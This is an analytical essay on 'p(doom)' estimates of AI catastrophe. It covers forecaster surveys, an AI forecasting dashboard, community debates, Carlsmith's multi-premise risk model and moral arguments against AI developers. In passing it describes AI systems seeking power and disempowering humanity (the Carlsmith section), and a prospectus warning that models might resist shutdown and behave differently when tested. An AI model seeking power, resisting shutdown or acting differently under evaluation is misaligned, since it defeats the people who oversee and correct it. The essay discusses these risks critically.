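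The experts' 5% for catastrophe by 2100 is also less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI progress in between surprised both groups. The two surveys used different experts, so the gap shows how much the answer depends on whom the institute invites, not that anyone became less worried. Groups of skilled forecasters can also disagree widely. Samotsvety, the team with the excellent record, once gave a 25% chance of an AI disaster when forecasters on the site Metaculus gave 2–2.5%. In *This 25% forecast is an order of magnitude different*, a puzzled reader asked whether forecasts of such risks deserve much weight.

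The panel makes explicit many of the assumptions hidden in an ordinary p(doom). Everyone forecasts the same outcome by the same deadline, and the two scenarios separate beliefs about AI progress from beliefs about its effects. The forecasters still have to guess how people will respond. Some explained that they expected governments to impose protections after smaller disasters, before an event could kill 10% of humanity, while others were less hopeful. Two panellists who both answer 5% could therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is and how well governments will deal with it. Readers can see such disagreements in the explanations, but not in the median.

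### AI models as forecasters

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models forecast disasters. Every week, four models search the web and submit probabilities with short explanations, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Because the models can answer hundreds of questions, the institute can ask about many deadlines and sizes of harm. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

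The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. The median chance that AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the figures were 1.1%, 8.5% and 19%. Harford's 8.5% for any cause by 2050 matches the launch post, but his "less than 5 per cent by 2050" for AI doesn't match the post's 6%. The dashboard may have changed in the twelve days before his column, or he may have made a mistake.

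The same launch post changes the meaning of someone else's estimate, although the organisation defines its own outcomes with great care. The post begins by saying that Dario Amodei estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and contrasts this with the experts' 2% by 2050. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", and he gave no deadline. The experts' 2% was for the death of a tenth of humanity.

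AIRO's median also doesn't show how widely its four models disagree. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The other two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, come from the same companies, so the four models' errors are unlikely to be independent. The models also search the web, so they may find and repeat the expert panel's results.

The models also estimated the risk if AI progressed faster. They forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, would be 176 in March 2027. When each model assumed a score that it gave only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. Applying that factor to the median forecast of 0.47% would give about 0.67%.

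The case for trusting the models rests mainly on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasters. According to Epoch AI, the test takes questions from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. Nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts, so the models can't have memorised them. In July 2026 a model matched the superforecasters on this test for the first time.

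That record is impressive on ordinary questions, but AIRO asks unusual ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with the institute's staff, reports that an earlier generation of models did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The staff expected newer models to be better but still behind the best humans. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. They usually start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little, which may work badly in a field that changes so fast. Or they may have made one big mistake about the speed of progress, which affected many forecasts at once and might not happen again.

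The institute's staff had little faith in telling a model to pretend that it expects rapid progress. They said the model just raises all its AI estimates without working out what would follow. To study cause and effect, the institute is instead using Freeciv, a strategy game in which a civilization grows over thousands of years. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to learn how often each result occurs. Nobody can do that with the real world, but the game may show whether a model that forecasts well can also predict the effects of a decision.

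It is harder to test whether forecasters stay accurate over decades. The superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, most of which resolved within months or a few years. The institute plans to check whether the tournament participants who were most accurate on questions for 2024 are also the most accurate on those for 2030 and 2050. The 2050 results won't be available until the forecasts of catastrophe by that year have also reached their deadline.

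## How alignment researchers argued over the term

While forecasters tried to improve the estimates, some people worried about AI wanted their allies to stop exchanging them. In January 2024, Isaac King called the term "actively harmful" in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. He wrote the essay for people trying to reduce the risk, and described it as "complete speculation" informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter.

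King first objected that the term is ambiguous. In the comments on King's essay, a LessWrong reader illustrated this with an imaginary conversation. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose own is 5%, asks why AI would kill everyone. Neither expects AI to kill everyone, but both think humans will very probably lose control of their future. Alice counts that as doom, while Bob accepts it as a consequence of building AI. They disagree about whether that outcome is acceptable, but their numbers make them seem to disagree about what will happen.

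King's second objection was that p(doom) is unpersuasive. He argued that most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that attaching one to a strange claim makes both easier to reject. Opponents call the number made up, and the conversation turns into an argument about probability theory. He pointed out that campaigners had warned about climate change and nuclear war without centring the discussion on probabilities. He recommended plain sentences such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

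One reader replied that if you only say AI is risky, people will answer that every technology is risky and we are still alive. The reader couldn't see how to counter that without probabilities. King said using probabilities would be fine in that case, because the other person would have brought them up.

The experiments on advice are weak evidence against King, since participants didn't dislike advisers for giving a percentage. But those forecasts were about ordinary events. The panic of September 2026 supports both sides, because Jacob Coxon's post had no percentage and Evan Hubinger's did.

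King's third criticism was that the term marks an in-group. Once outsiders see "doomers" as a single group, they can dismiss all of them as soon as one makes a bad argument. One reader objected that believing AI may kill everyone sets a person apart far more than using the term does. King answered that people often reject a label but accept the idea behind it. Another reader, for example, wanted to slow AI down but had avoided the effective altruism movement because of its association with atheism.

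### The dispute in 2026

Two years later, a contributor to LessWrong called p(doom) a "dumb meme" for some new reasons. The contributor had met people who thought AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but would keep a few thousand alive for science, and who therefore put their p(doom) at about 0%. The contributor also objected that someone who hears "40%" may think they have understood it, but didn't mind statements like "I'm worried about AI" because listeners know those are vague.

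The same contributor argued that a p(doom) can hide the most useful thing a person knows. Imagine a gloomy man who has always put the odds of extinction at 99 to 1, for no good reason. He then studies a promising alignment technique and lowers them to 9 to 1. His p(doom) is still 90%, so he sounds like a messenger of bad news. But the evidence he found favours survival by a factor of

99 / 9 = 11

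People would learn more about the technique by asking what had changed his mind than by asking only for his p(doom), which mostly reflected his temperament.

Liron Shapira, who built his podcast around the question, granted much of this. He wrote that if everyone's answer were between 10% and 90%, debating whether 30% or 70% was better would be a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests fall outside that range or reject the question. He cited a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, whose p(doom) was above 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, whose p(doom) was below 0.1%. Shapira thought their numbers explained their different policies well.

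He estimated that the answer gives him only about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. That is about right. If a third of guests fall outside the range, finding out which side of the line a guest is on provides

−(1/3) × log₂(1/3) − (2/3) × log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

This supports asking the question at the start of an interview, but does little to support publishing a ranking to the nearest percentage point. It also doesn't show that the numbers cause the policy views, since someone may settle on a low p(doom) because they dislike regulation.

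Others defended the question as a way to get past politeness. One reader had met cheerful researchers who never mentioned the danger but sometimes turned out to think everyone would probably die. When asked how large the risk was, they said "high", which a climate scientist might also say about climate change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that p(doom) is at least catchy enough to make people think about a danger they would otherwise ignore. The critic agreed that this was a benefit but didn't accept that p(doom) and silence were the only choices.

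Another LessWrong contributor wrote a partial defence, saying they would use the number to decide what to discuss with someone who works at a leading AI company. If the person says less than 1%, the conversation should start with the basic arguments, but if they say 80%, it can go straight to what someone in their job ought to do. The contributor thought the number was of little use between two people who already know the arguments.

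The defender conceded that people mean different things by p(doom), and that once they know the accepted answer, they may copy each other or hesitate to hold an unusual view. The proposed use could make that worse, because the defender assumed that someone below 1% probably didn't know the arguments or was "maybe dumb in some ways". Yann LeCun has heard the arguments many times and is still far below 1%. A less famous employee with a similar estimate might say 5% to avoid being judged that way.

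### Publishing the steps behind a number

Another way to make a p(doom) more useful is to publish the reasoning that produced it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the best-known example while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. (He has since joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model Claude, according to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.)

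Joe Carlsmith considered one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He focused on systems that make plans, understand how power would help carry them out, and outperform the best humans at work such as science, strategy or persuasion. He broke the case for this disaster into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

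| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
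| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and gave reasons for each probability. He set the fifth at only 40%, for example, because $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humanity losing control. He told readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

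Readers can replace any number they disagree with. Some critics have mocked the 80% for incentives, now that companies are spending fortunes on AI agents. But raising it to 100% only increases the total to 6.4%. A reader who thinks recent progress has settled the first two premises can set both to 100%, and the total becomes

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

Carlsmith had published a probability for each premise, but when he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, his note in the report gave only the new total. Readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. Doubling his probability for the third premise would have raised the total that far, and so would smaller increases for several premises.

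### Whether many steps make the answer too low

Nate Soares praised the report but thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put his own numbers into a three-premise version of the argument that Carlsmith had included in an appendix.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
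| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. The first premise accounts for a factor of 1.3, the second for 2.7 and the third for nearly 5. So they disagree much more about whether people could contain powerful AI than about whether it is coming.

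In the discussion that followed, Carlsmith expected smaller disasters to provoke a strong response, as the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had. Soares expected civilization to waste any such warning, noting that even COVID-19 hadn't led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also thought an AI able to cause $1 trillion of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so a useful warning might never come. They wouldn't have reached this disagreement nearly as quickly by comparing only their estimates of 5% and 77%.

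Soares also objected to multiplying the premises' probabilities, because people who want to seem reasonable avoid probabilities near 100%, so every extra premise lowers the product. Someone who gives each premise about 50% will get about 12.5% with three premises and about 1.6% with six, whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

Part of the problem is that people forget to update as they go through the list. Suppose a disaster needs three steps, each of which has a 50% chance when considered alone. Multiplying gives 12.5%. But suppose all three depend on whether AI is hard to control, which is equally likely to be true or false. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The chance of all three is then

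0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

The rule for multiplying probabilities still works, but it is a mistake to leave the second and third steps at 50%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step should get 82% and the third 89%.

Carlsmith had listed this problem in his report, along with the risk that additional premises lower the total. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so his 5% was strictly a minimum. But he argued that a shorter list can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some predictions really do require several things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then getting struck by lightning. He thought that if one hidden cause connects the steps, the author should make that cause a premise.

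Carlsmith's three-premise version also gave about 5%, but he had deliberately made the two versions agree, so this is weak evidence that the method is sound. Soares accidentally provided a better test when he quickly answered the six-premise version too and got 69%, compared with 77% for the three-premise version. His estimate fell, as he had predicted, but the drop was tiny compared with the gap between him and Carlsmith. This suggests that they disagree mainly about AI, although it is only one person's attempt and Soares was on guard against the fallacy.

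In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter objected that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that it won't happen, which seemed far too sure. Carlsmith replied that critics would mostly turn out to disagree with his premises, not with multiplying their probabilities. A forecaster in the same thread said that good forecasters often split questions this way, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The longest chain the forecaster could remember using had four steps.

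Soares suggested splitting survival into conditions as well. In an example whose numbers he didn't endorse, humanity needs 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), which gives survival only a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that humanity might survive without all three. If someone tries both methods and gets a low chance of doom from one and a low chance of survival from the other, they have at least learned that the framing is affecting their answer.

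### Estimates that change what they predict

The 2026 critic also called p(doom) fatalistic. If someone asked you for the probability that you will say "Zimbabwe" in the next minute, you could decide whether to say it. P(doom) also depends on what people choose to do, and they may choose differently after hearing an estimate.

Suppose the risk of doom is 20% without a strict safety law and 5% with one, and a famous researcher thinks the law has a one-in-three chance of passing. Her p(doom) is

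(2/3) × 20% + (1/3) × 5% = 15%

She announces it, the public is alarmed, and the chance of the law rises to 80%. The risk is now

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%

Because her warning worked, her 15% estimate is wrong. To allow for the warning's effect in advance, she would have to predict how the public would react to each number she might announce. The two conditional estimates, 20% without the law and 5% with it, remain correct however people react. They also show how much the law would help, which the single 15% figure doesn't. Paul Christiano gave estimates of this kind, with and without efforts to prevent a takeover.

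A prediction can also help make itself true. The critic gave the example of a company leader who says rivals will never slow down. The rivals may conclude that the leader doesn't intend to slow down either, and so keep racing.

Several readers thought this objection mattered only for powerful people. One estimated that his own choices could change the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points, so he could state a p(doom) much as he would forecast the weather. Another compared p(doom) to asking whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals, which is worth asking even though the answer depends on what everyone does. The objection is stronger for someone like Hubinger, whose estimate spread worldwide.

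### What to ask instead

People on both sides of the argument suggested other questions, and researchers and interviewers already use versions of several.

| Question | Where people use it |
|---|---|
| How likely is powerful AI, and how likely is disaster if it arrives? | Carlsmith's premises |
| What would change your mind? | The Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and worried experts |
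| What has already changed your mind? | Interviews with returning guests, such as Noah Smith on *Doom Debates* |
| How much would a particular policy reduce the risk? | The institute's forecasts of epidemics with and without safeguards |
| Which policy follows from your view? | Debates such as Tegmark and Ball's |

The partial defence also suggested asking "How does the world survive?", which makes both optimists and pessimists describe how catastrophe could be avoided. Its author had a p(doom) of about 80% and attributed most of the other 20% to the possibility that the US government would stop everyone from building superintelligence until it was safe. Because the author had explained the 20%, a reader was able to ask immediately why AI research might not just stall, which the reader thought deserved at least 10–20% by itself.

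The critic suggested asking "How worried are you that superintelligent AI could wipe out human civilization?" in casual conversation, because it can be answered without a number. The answer is less likely to seem falsely precise, but it can be as vague as Sundar Pichai's "pretty high". The critic advised people who do want a number to settle which event it refers to before giving one.

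## Using developers' own estimates as an argument against them

Critics of AI companies have turned their staff's estimates into a moral argument against them. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI developers think there is a substantial chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. Their work adds to that chance.
3. Nobody may impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it.
4. So the developers should stop, or somebody should stop them.

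Critics can use developers' own estimates of the risk as the first premise of an argument against them. Evan Hubinger says more than 10%, Dario Amodei has said 25%, and journalists credit Elon Musk with up to 20%. PauseAI hints at the rest of the argument by listing one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette just below Amodei's estimate. Unlike Russian roulette players, though, AI developers would be putting other people at risk too.

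### Sanders and Newport

The US senator Bernie Sanders has argued along these lines since at least March 2026. His draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of data centres, begins by citing warnings of catastrophe from "leading experts and industry leaders". On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to pause AI development.

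Sanders's letter contains no p(doom). He mentions the July hack of Hugging Face and a warning from the companies' own scientists, then quotes three promises the companies made and tells them to "stand by your words." In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta said it would stop if a model posed a critical risk that it couldn't reduce, and OpenAI said it would halt at a "critical" threshold until it had strong safeguards.

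This version of the argument doesn't need a general rule about imposing risks, because most people already agree that companies should keep their promises. But each promise was conditional, and Sanders simply asserts that AI has reached the critical threshold. Meta could reply that it can reduce the risk.

On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders as writing that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, "it is irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward". Altman made a milder admission that week, saying that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", as Common Dreams reports.

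The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. A person who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is much broader than the mind "smarter than any human" in Sanders's announcement. The ban could therefore cover systems that Hubinger considers low-risk, and his estimate wouldn't support banning those.

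The computer scientist Cal Newport is harsher in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He writes that Anthropic's staff believe they are building a weapon of mass destruction that they probably can't control, and that they "declared that they have no interest in stopping". The two posts he quotes, from Hubinger and Samuel Marks, contain no such declaration. But neither man said he would stop, and Newport's question of why they carry on is fair.

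### How safe an airliner has to be

The third premise can't forbid every risk, because people impose small risks on each other whenever they drive a car or fly a plane over a town. It needs a limit, and aviation has an official one. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants any failure that would cause a catastrophic airliner crash to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. If an airliner could stay in the air for ten years, or 87,600 hours, the chance of such a failure would be

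87,600 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.009%

Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years is over 1,000 times as high as the limit for an aircraft failure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the limit applies to each type of failure separately, and regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about a hundred types. Multiplying by a hundred gives a total of about 0.9%, which is still less than a tenth of Hubinger's figure. A crash also kills at most a few hundred people, most of whom chose to fly.

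Engineers can support the aviation figure with tests and records of failed parts, but nobody can support Hubinger's figure that way. This difference doesn't help the developers much, because a manufacturer who told regulators that nobody could estimate the chance of a crash wouldn't get permission to carry passengers.

### "Somebody else would build it"

One reply from AI companies is that stopping wouldn't remove the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". According to Eastern Eye, Jacob Coxon says the companies race because they think a rival might build superintelligence first.

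In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport mocks this excuse by imagining Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, but that it can't do anything about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. The excuse is absurd for Ford because it could keep its customers safe by fixing or withdrawing its trucks. But closing Anthropic wouldn't protect its customers if a rival's superintelligence then killed everyone.

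The reply works only if somebody else would build it about as soon. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto argues that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten their lead. If he is right, either company could delay the technology considerably by stopping.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Yet he wants to pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. So a person can take the Chinese threat seriously and still reject the idea that companies must therefore carry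 on.

Anthropic also claims a good deal of influence over its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after hearing about it from a few people. When he promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

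Amodei can't claim this influence and also assume that rivals would behave exactly the same whatever Anthropic did. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its main product, so rivals might copy the first but not the second.

### The benefits

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has a personal reason to consider the harm of delay.

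That cost could be enormous. Suppose powerful AI would prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. A 10% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people is an expected loss of 830 million lives. To make up for it, accepting the risk would have to bring AI forward by

830 million / 30 million ≈ 28 years

If the company's own work added only one percentage point to the risk, the answer would be about three years. Whether the benefits are large enough therefore depends on the second premise, that the company's work adds to the danger. (The calculation also leaves out everybody not yet born, who would count heavily against taking the risk.)

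The third premise is that people's consent is needed even if the benefits are larger than the risk. A surgeon has to ask a patient before performing an operation, even one that will probably help. Nobody can ask eight billion people individually, so the closest substitute is a decision by their governments. Amodei accepts some of this, writing in his September essay that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

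### Does a careful company lower the risk?

Amodei objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small. He helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make AI safer overall than it would be without that company. If Anthropic has done so, the second premise is false for Anthropic.

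A p(doom) estimates the total risk, so it can't show whether a particular company has raised or lowered that risk. Suppose the risk would be 20% without the company. Other developers adopt its safety methods, which lowers the risk by three percentage points, but its products also make rivals hurry, which raises it again.

| | Rivals hurry a little | Rivals hurry a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the company | 20% | 20% |
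| Effect of its safety methods | −3 points | −3 points |
| Effect of the faster race | +2 points | +5 points |
| Risk with the company | 19% | 22% |

In either case, the company's chief executive could honestly put the risk at "about 20%". The company saves an expected 83 million lives in the first case and causes an expected 166 million deaths in the second. To find out which case is closer to the truth, an interviewer has to ask for two estimates of the risk, one with the company and one without it.

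Amodei admits there is "a real tension here". A leading company has more influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall. Yet in September he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, a company that has brought those capabilities forward by a year or two has greatly increased the risk.

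Voluntary delays may not offset much of a company's role in speeding up the field. Anthropic has agreed to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay it by only two or three days. He says his model probably slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, but a company that had sped up the field by a year would still have offset only a small part of that.

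Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks whether AI creates certain dangers or only brings them forward. If it is possible to design a virus that kills everyone, people might eventually do it without AI. He concludes that governments should guard against such viruses with or without AI. But bringing the danger forward can still be deadly if the virus is released before the factories needed to make vaccines are built.

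It also matters whether one company stops or all of them do. Suppose five companies are building AI and the total risk is 20%. If any one company quit alone, the others would be less careful and the risk would rise to 21%. If all five quit, it would fall to 1%. Each company could truthfully say that it lowers the risk, although together they raise it by 19 percentage points. The argument would then give governments a strong reason to stop all five, but no single company a reason to quit.

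In July, some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter calling for a coordinated slowdown. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted a way to verify the slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

Amodei supports slowing down but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is weaker than it seems, because it doesn't apply if Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Hubinger says, but still thinks a plan is possible.

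### The marketing charge

The first premise fails if the developers don't mean what they say. The Los Angeles Times columnist who dismissed the extinction warnings suggests that Anthropic may be "doom-bragging", or advertising how powerful its product is by calling it dangerous. Others suspect the companies of seeking regulation that would keep out new competitors, according to the newspaper.

Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology concedes that a warning can make a product sound too powerful to do without. But politicians responded to the September warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. He concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure". He thinks the whistleblowers themselves have more to gain, because they can get book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with groups that campaign against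 AI.

In late September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI in a leaked draft of its prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company before it first sells shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, about 80 of the draft's 261 pages covered risks, and only 48 described the business. In the prospectus for SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, about 38 of 277 pages covered risks.

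The draft also said that Anthropic's models might resist shutdown, and that they may notice when the company is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety. The public version, released on 26 October, kept the phrase about existential risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing.

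The prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Companies have to warn investors about risks, and lawyers would rather mention too many than have shareholders sue over one they left out. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the list of risks also covers Amodei's reputation. The phrase "could pose" doesn't indicate how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is.

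But the prospectus doesn't look much like an advertisement either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), the investment analyst Trevor Noren pointed out that misbehaving models could prevent the companies from growing as planned, and said ordinary investors had "every reason to question that path". Anthropic was still seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice its last private valuation. The warnings may have hurt it with investors, but evidently not enough to make it lower its target.

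The columnist also suggests that the warning might distract investors from Anthropic's losses. If that was the aim, it did not work well, because reports of the leak mentioned both the existential risks and an operating loss of about $8 billion in 2025.

Whether the suspicion about regulation is warranted depends on which rules a company asks for. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers of the most advanced models should test them, publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. These duties would take up a larger share of a small company's budget than of a big one's. But Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips, and a newcomer with enough money to compete at that scale could also afford an evaluator.

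A limit on the speed of progress could help leading developers more than their competitors, since it might stop the competitors from catching up. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This possible benefit is a reason to look closely at his proposal, but it doesn't show that his fears are false or insincere.

### Using a number you think is baseless

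A day after his first post, Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligence and that nobody knows if it is possible. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Yet he treats the employees' fear of extinction as a reason for the government to intervene, which can look like a contradiction.

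Suppose a man throws a grenade into a crowd, believing there is a 10% chance it is live, and it turns out to be a replica. The crowd was never in danger, but the man is clearly reckless and nobody should let him handle real weapons. Even though his estimate was wrong about the grenade, it shows what he was willing to do to other people, but not that the police should have evacuated the city.

Newport mostly uses the estimates in the first way. He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do, and he gives OpenAI's "reckless" July experiments as an example. That argument holds even if superintelligence is impossible, but his claim that Anthropic threatened to kill billions of people does not, because he thinks the company has no way of doing so.

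His remedy also fits his view of the danger. He wants companies to stop giving AI agents hacking tools and letting them run for days without supervision, which he says would cost them almost no revenue. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence is much more drastic, and a critic who calls the 10% estimate baseless would need other evidence to support the ban.

A critic also has to choose between this argument and the charge that the warnings are marketing. If the warnings are only a sales pitch, they don't reveal what developers believe, and the first premise is unsupported. Newport has accused AI companies of "doom trolling", but he now says that much of their irresponsible behaviour really comes from their commitment to futurist ideas.

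The developers have a consistency problem too. An employee who puts the risk at 10% can't defend going ahead by saying that nobody can know the number, any more than the man with the grenade could. He has to explain why going ahead is right given his own estimate, and his best explanation is that his company reduces the total risk.

Critics who repeat the developers' numbers also risk spreading them. Someone who says "even Anthropic's own staff put it at 10%" may mean only that the staff are reckless, but many listeners will conclude that the chance of extinction is 10%.
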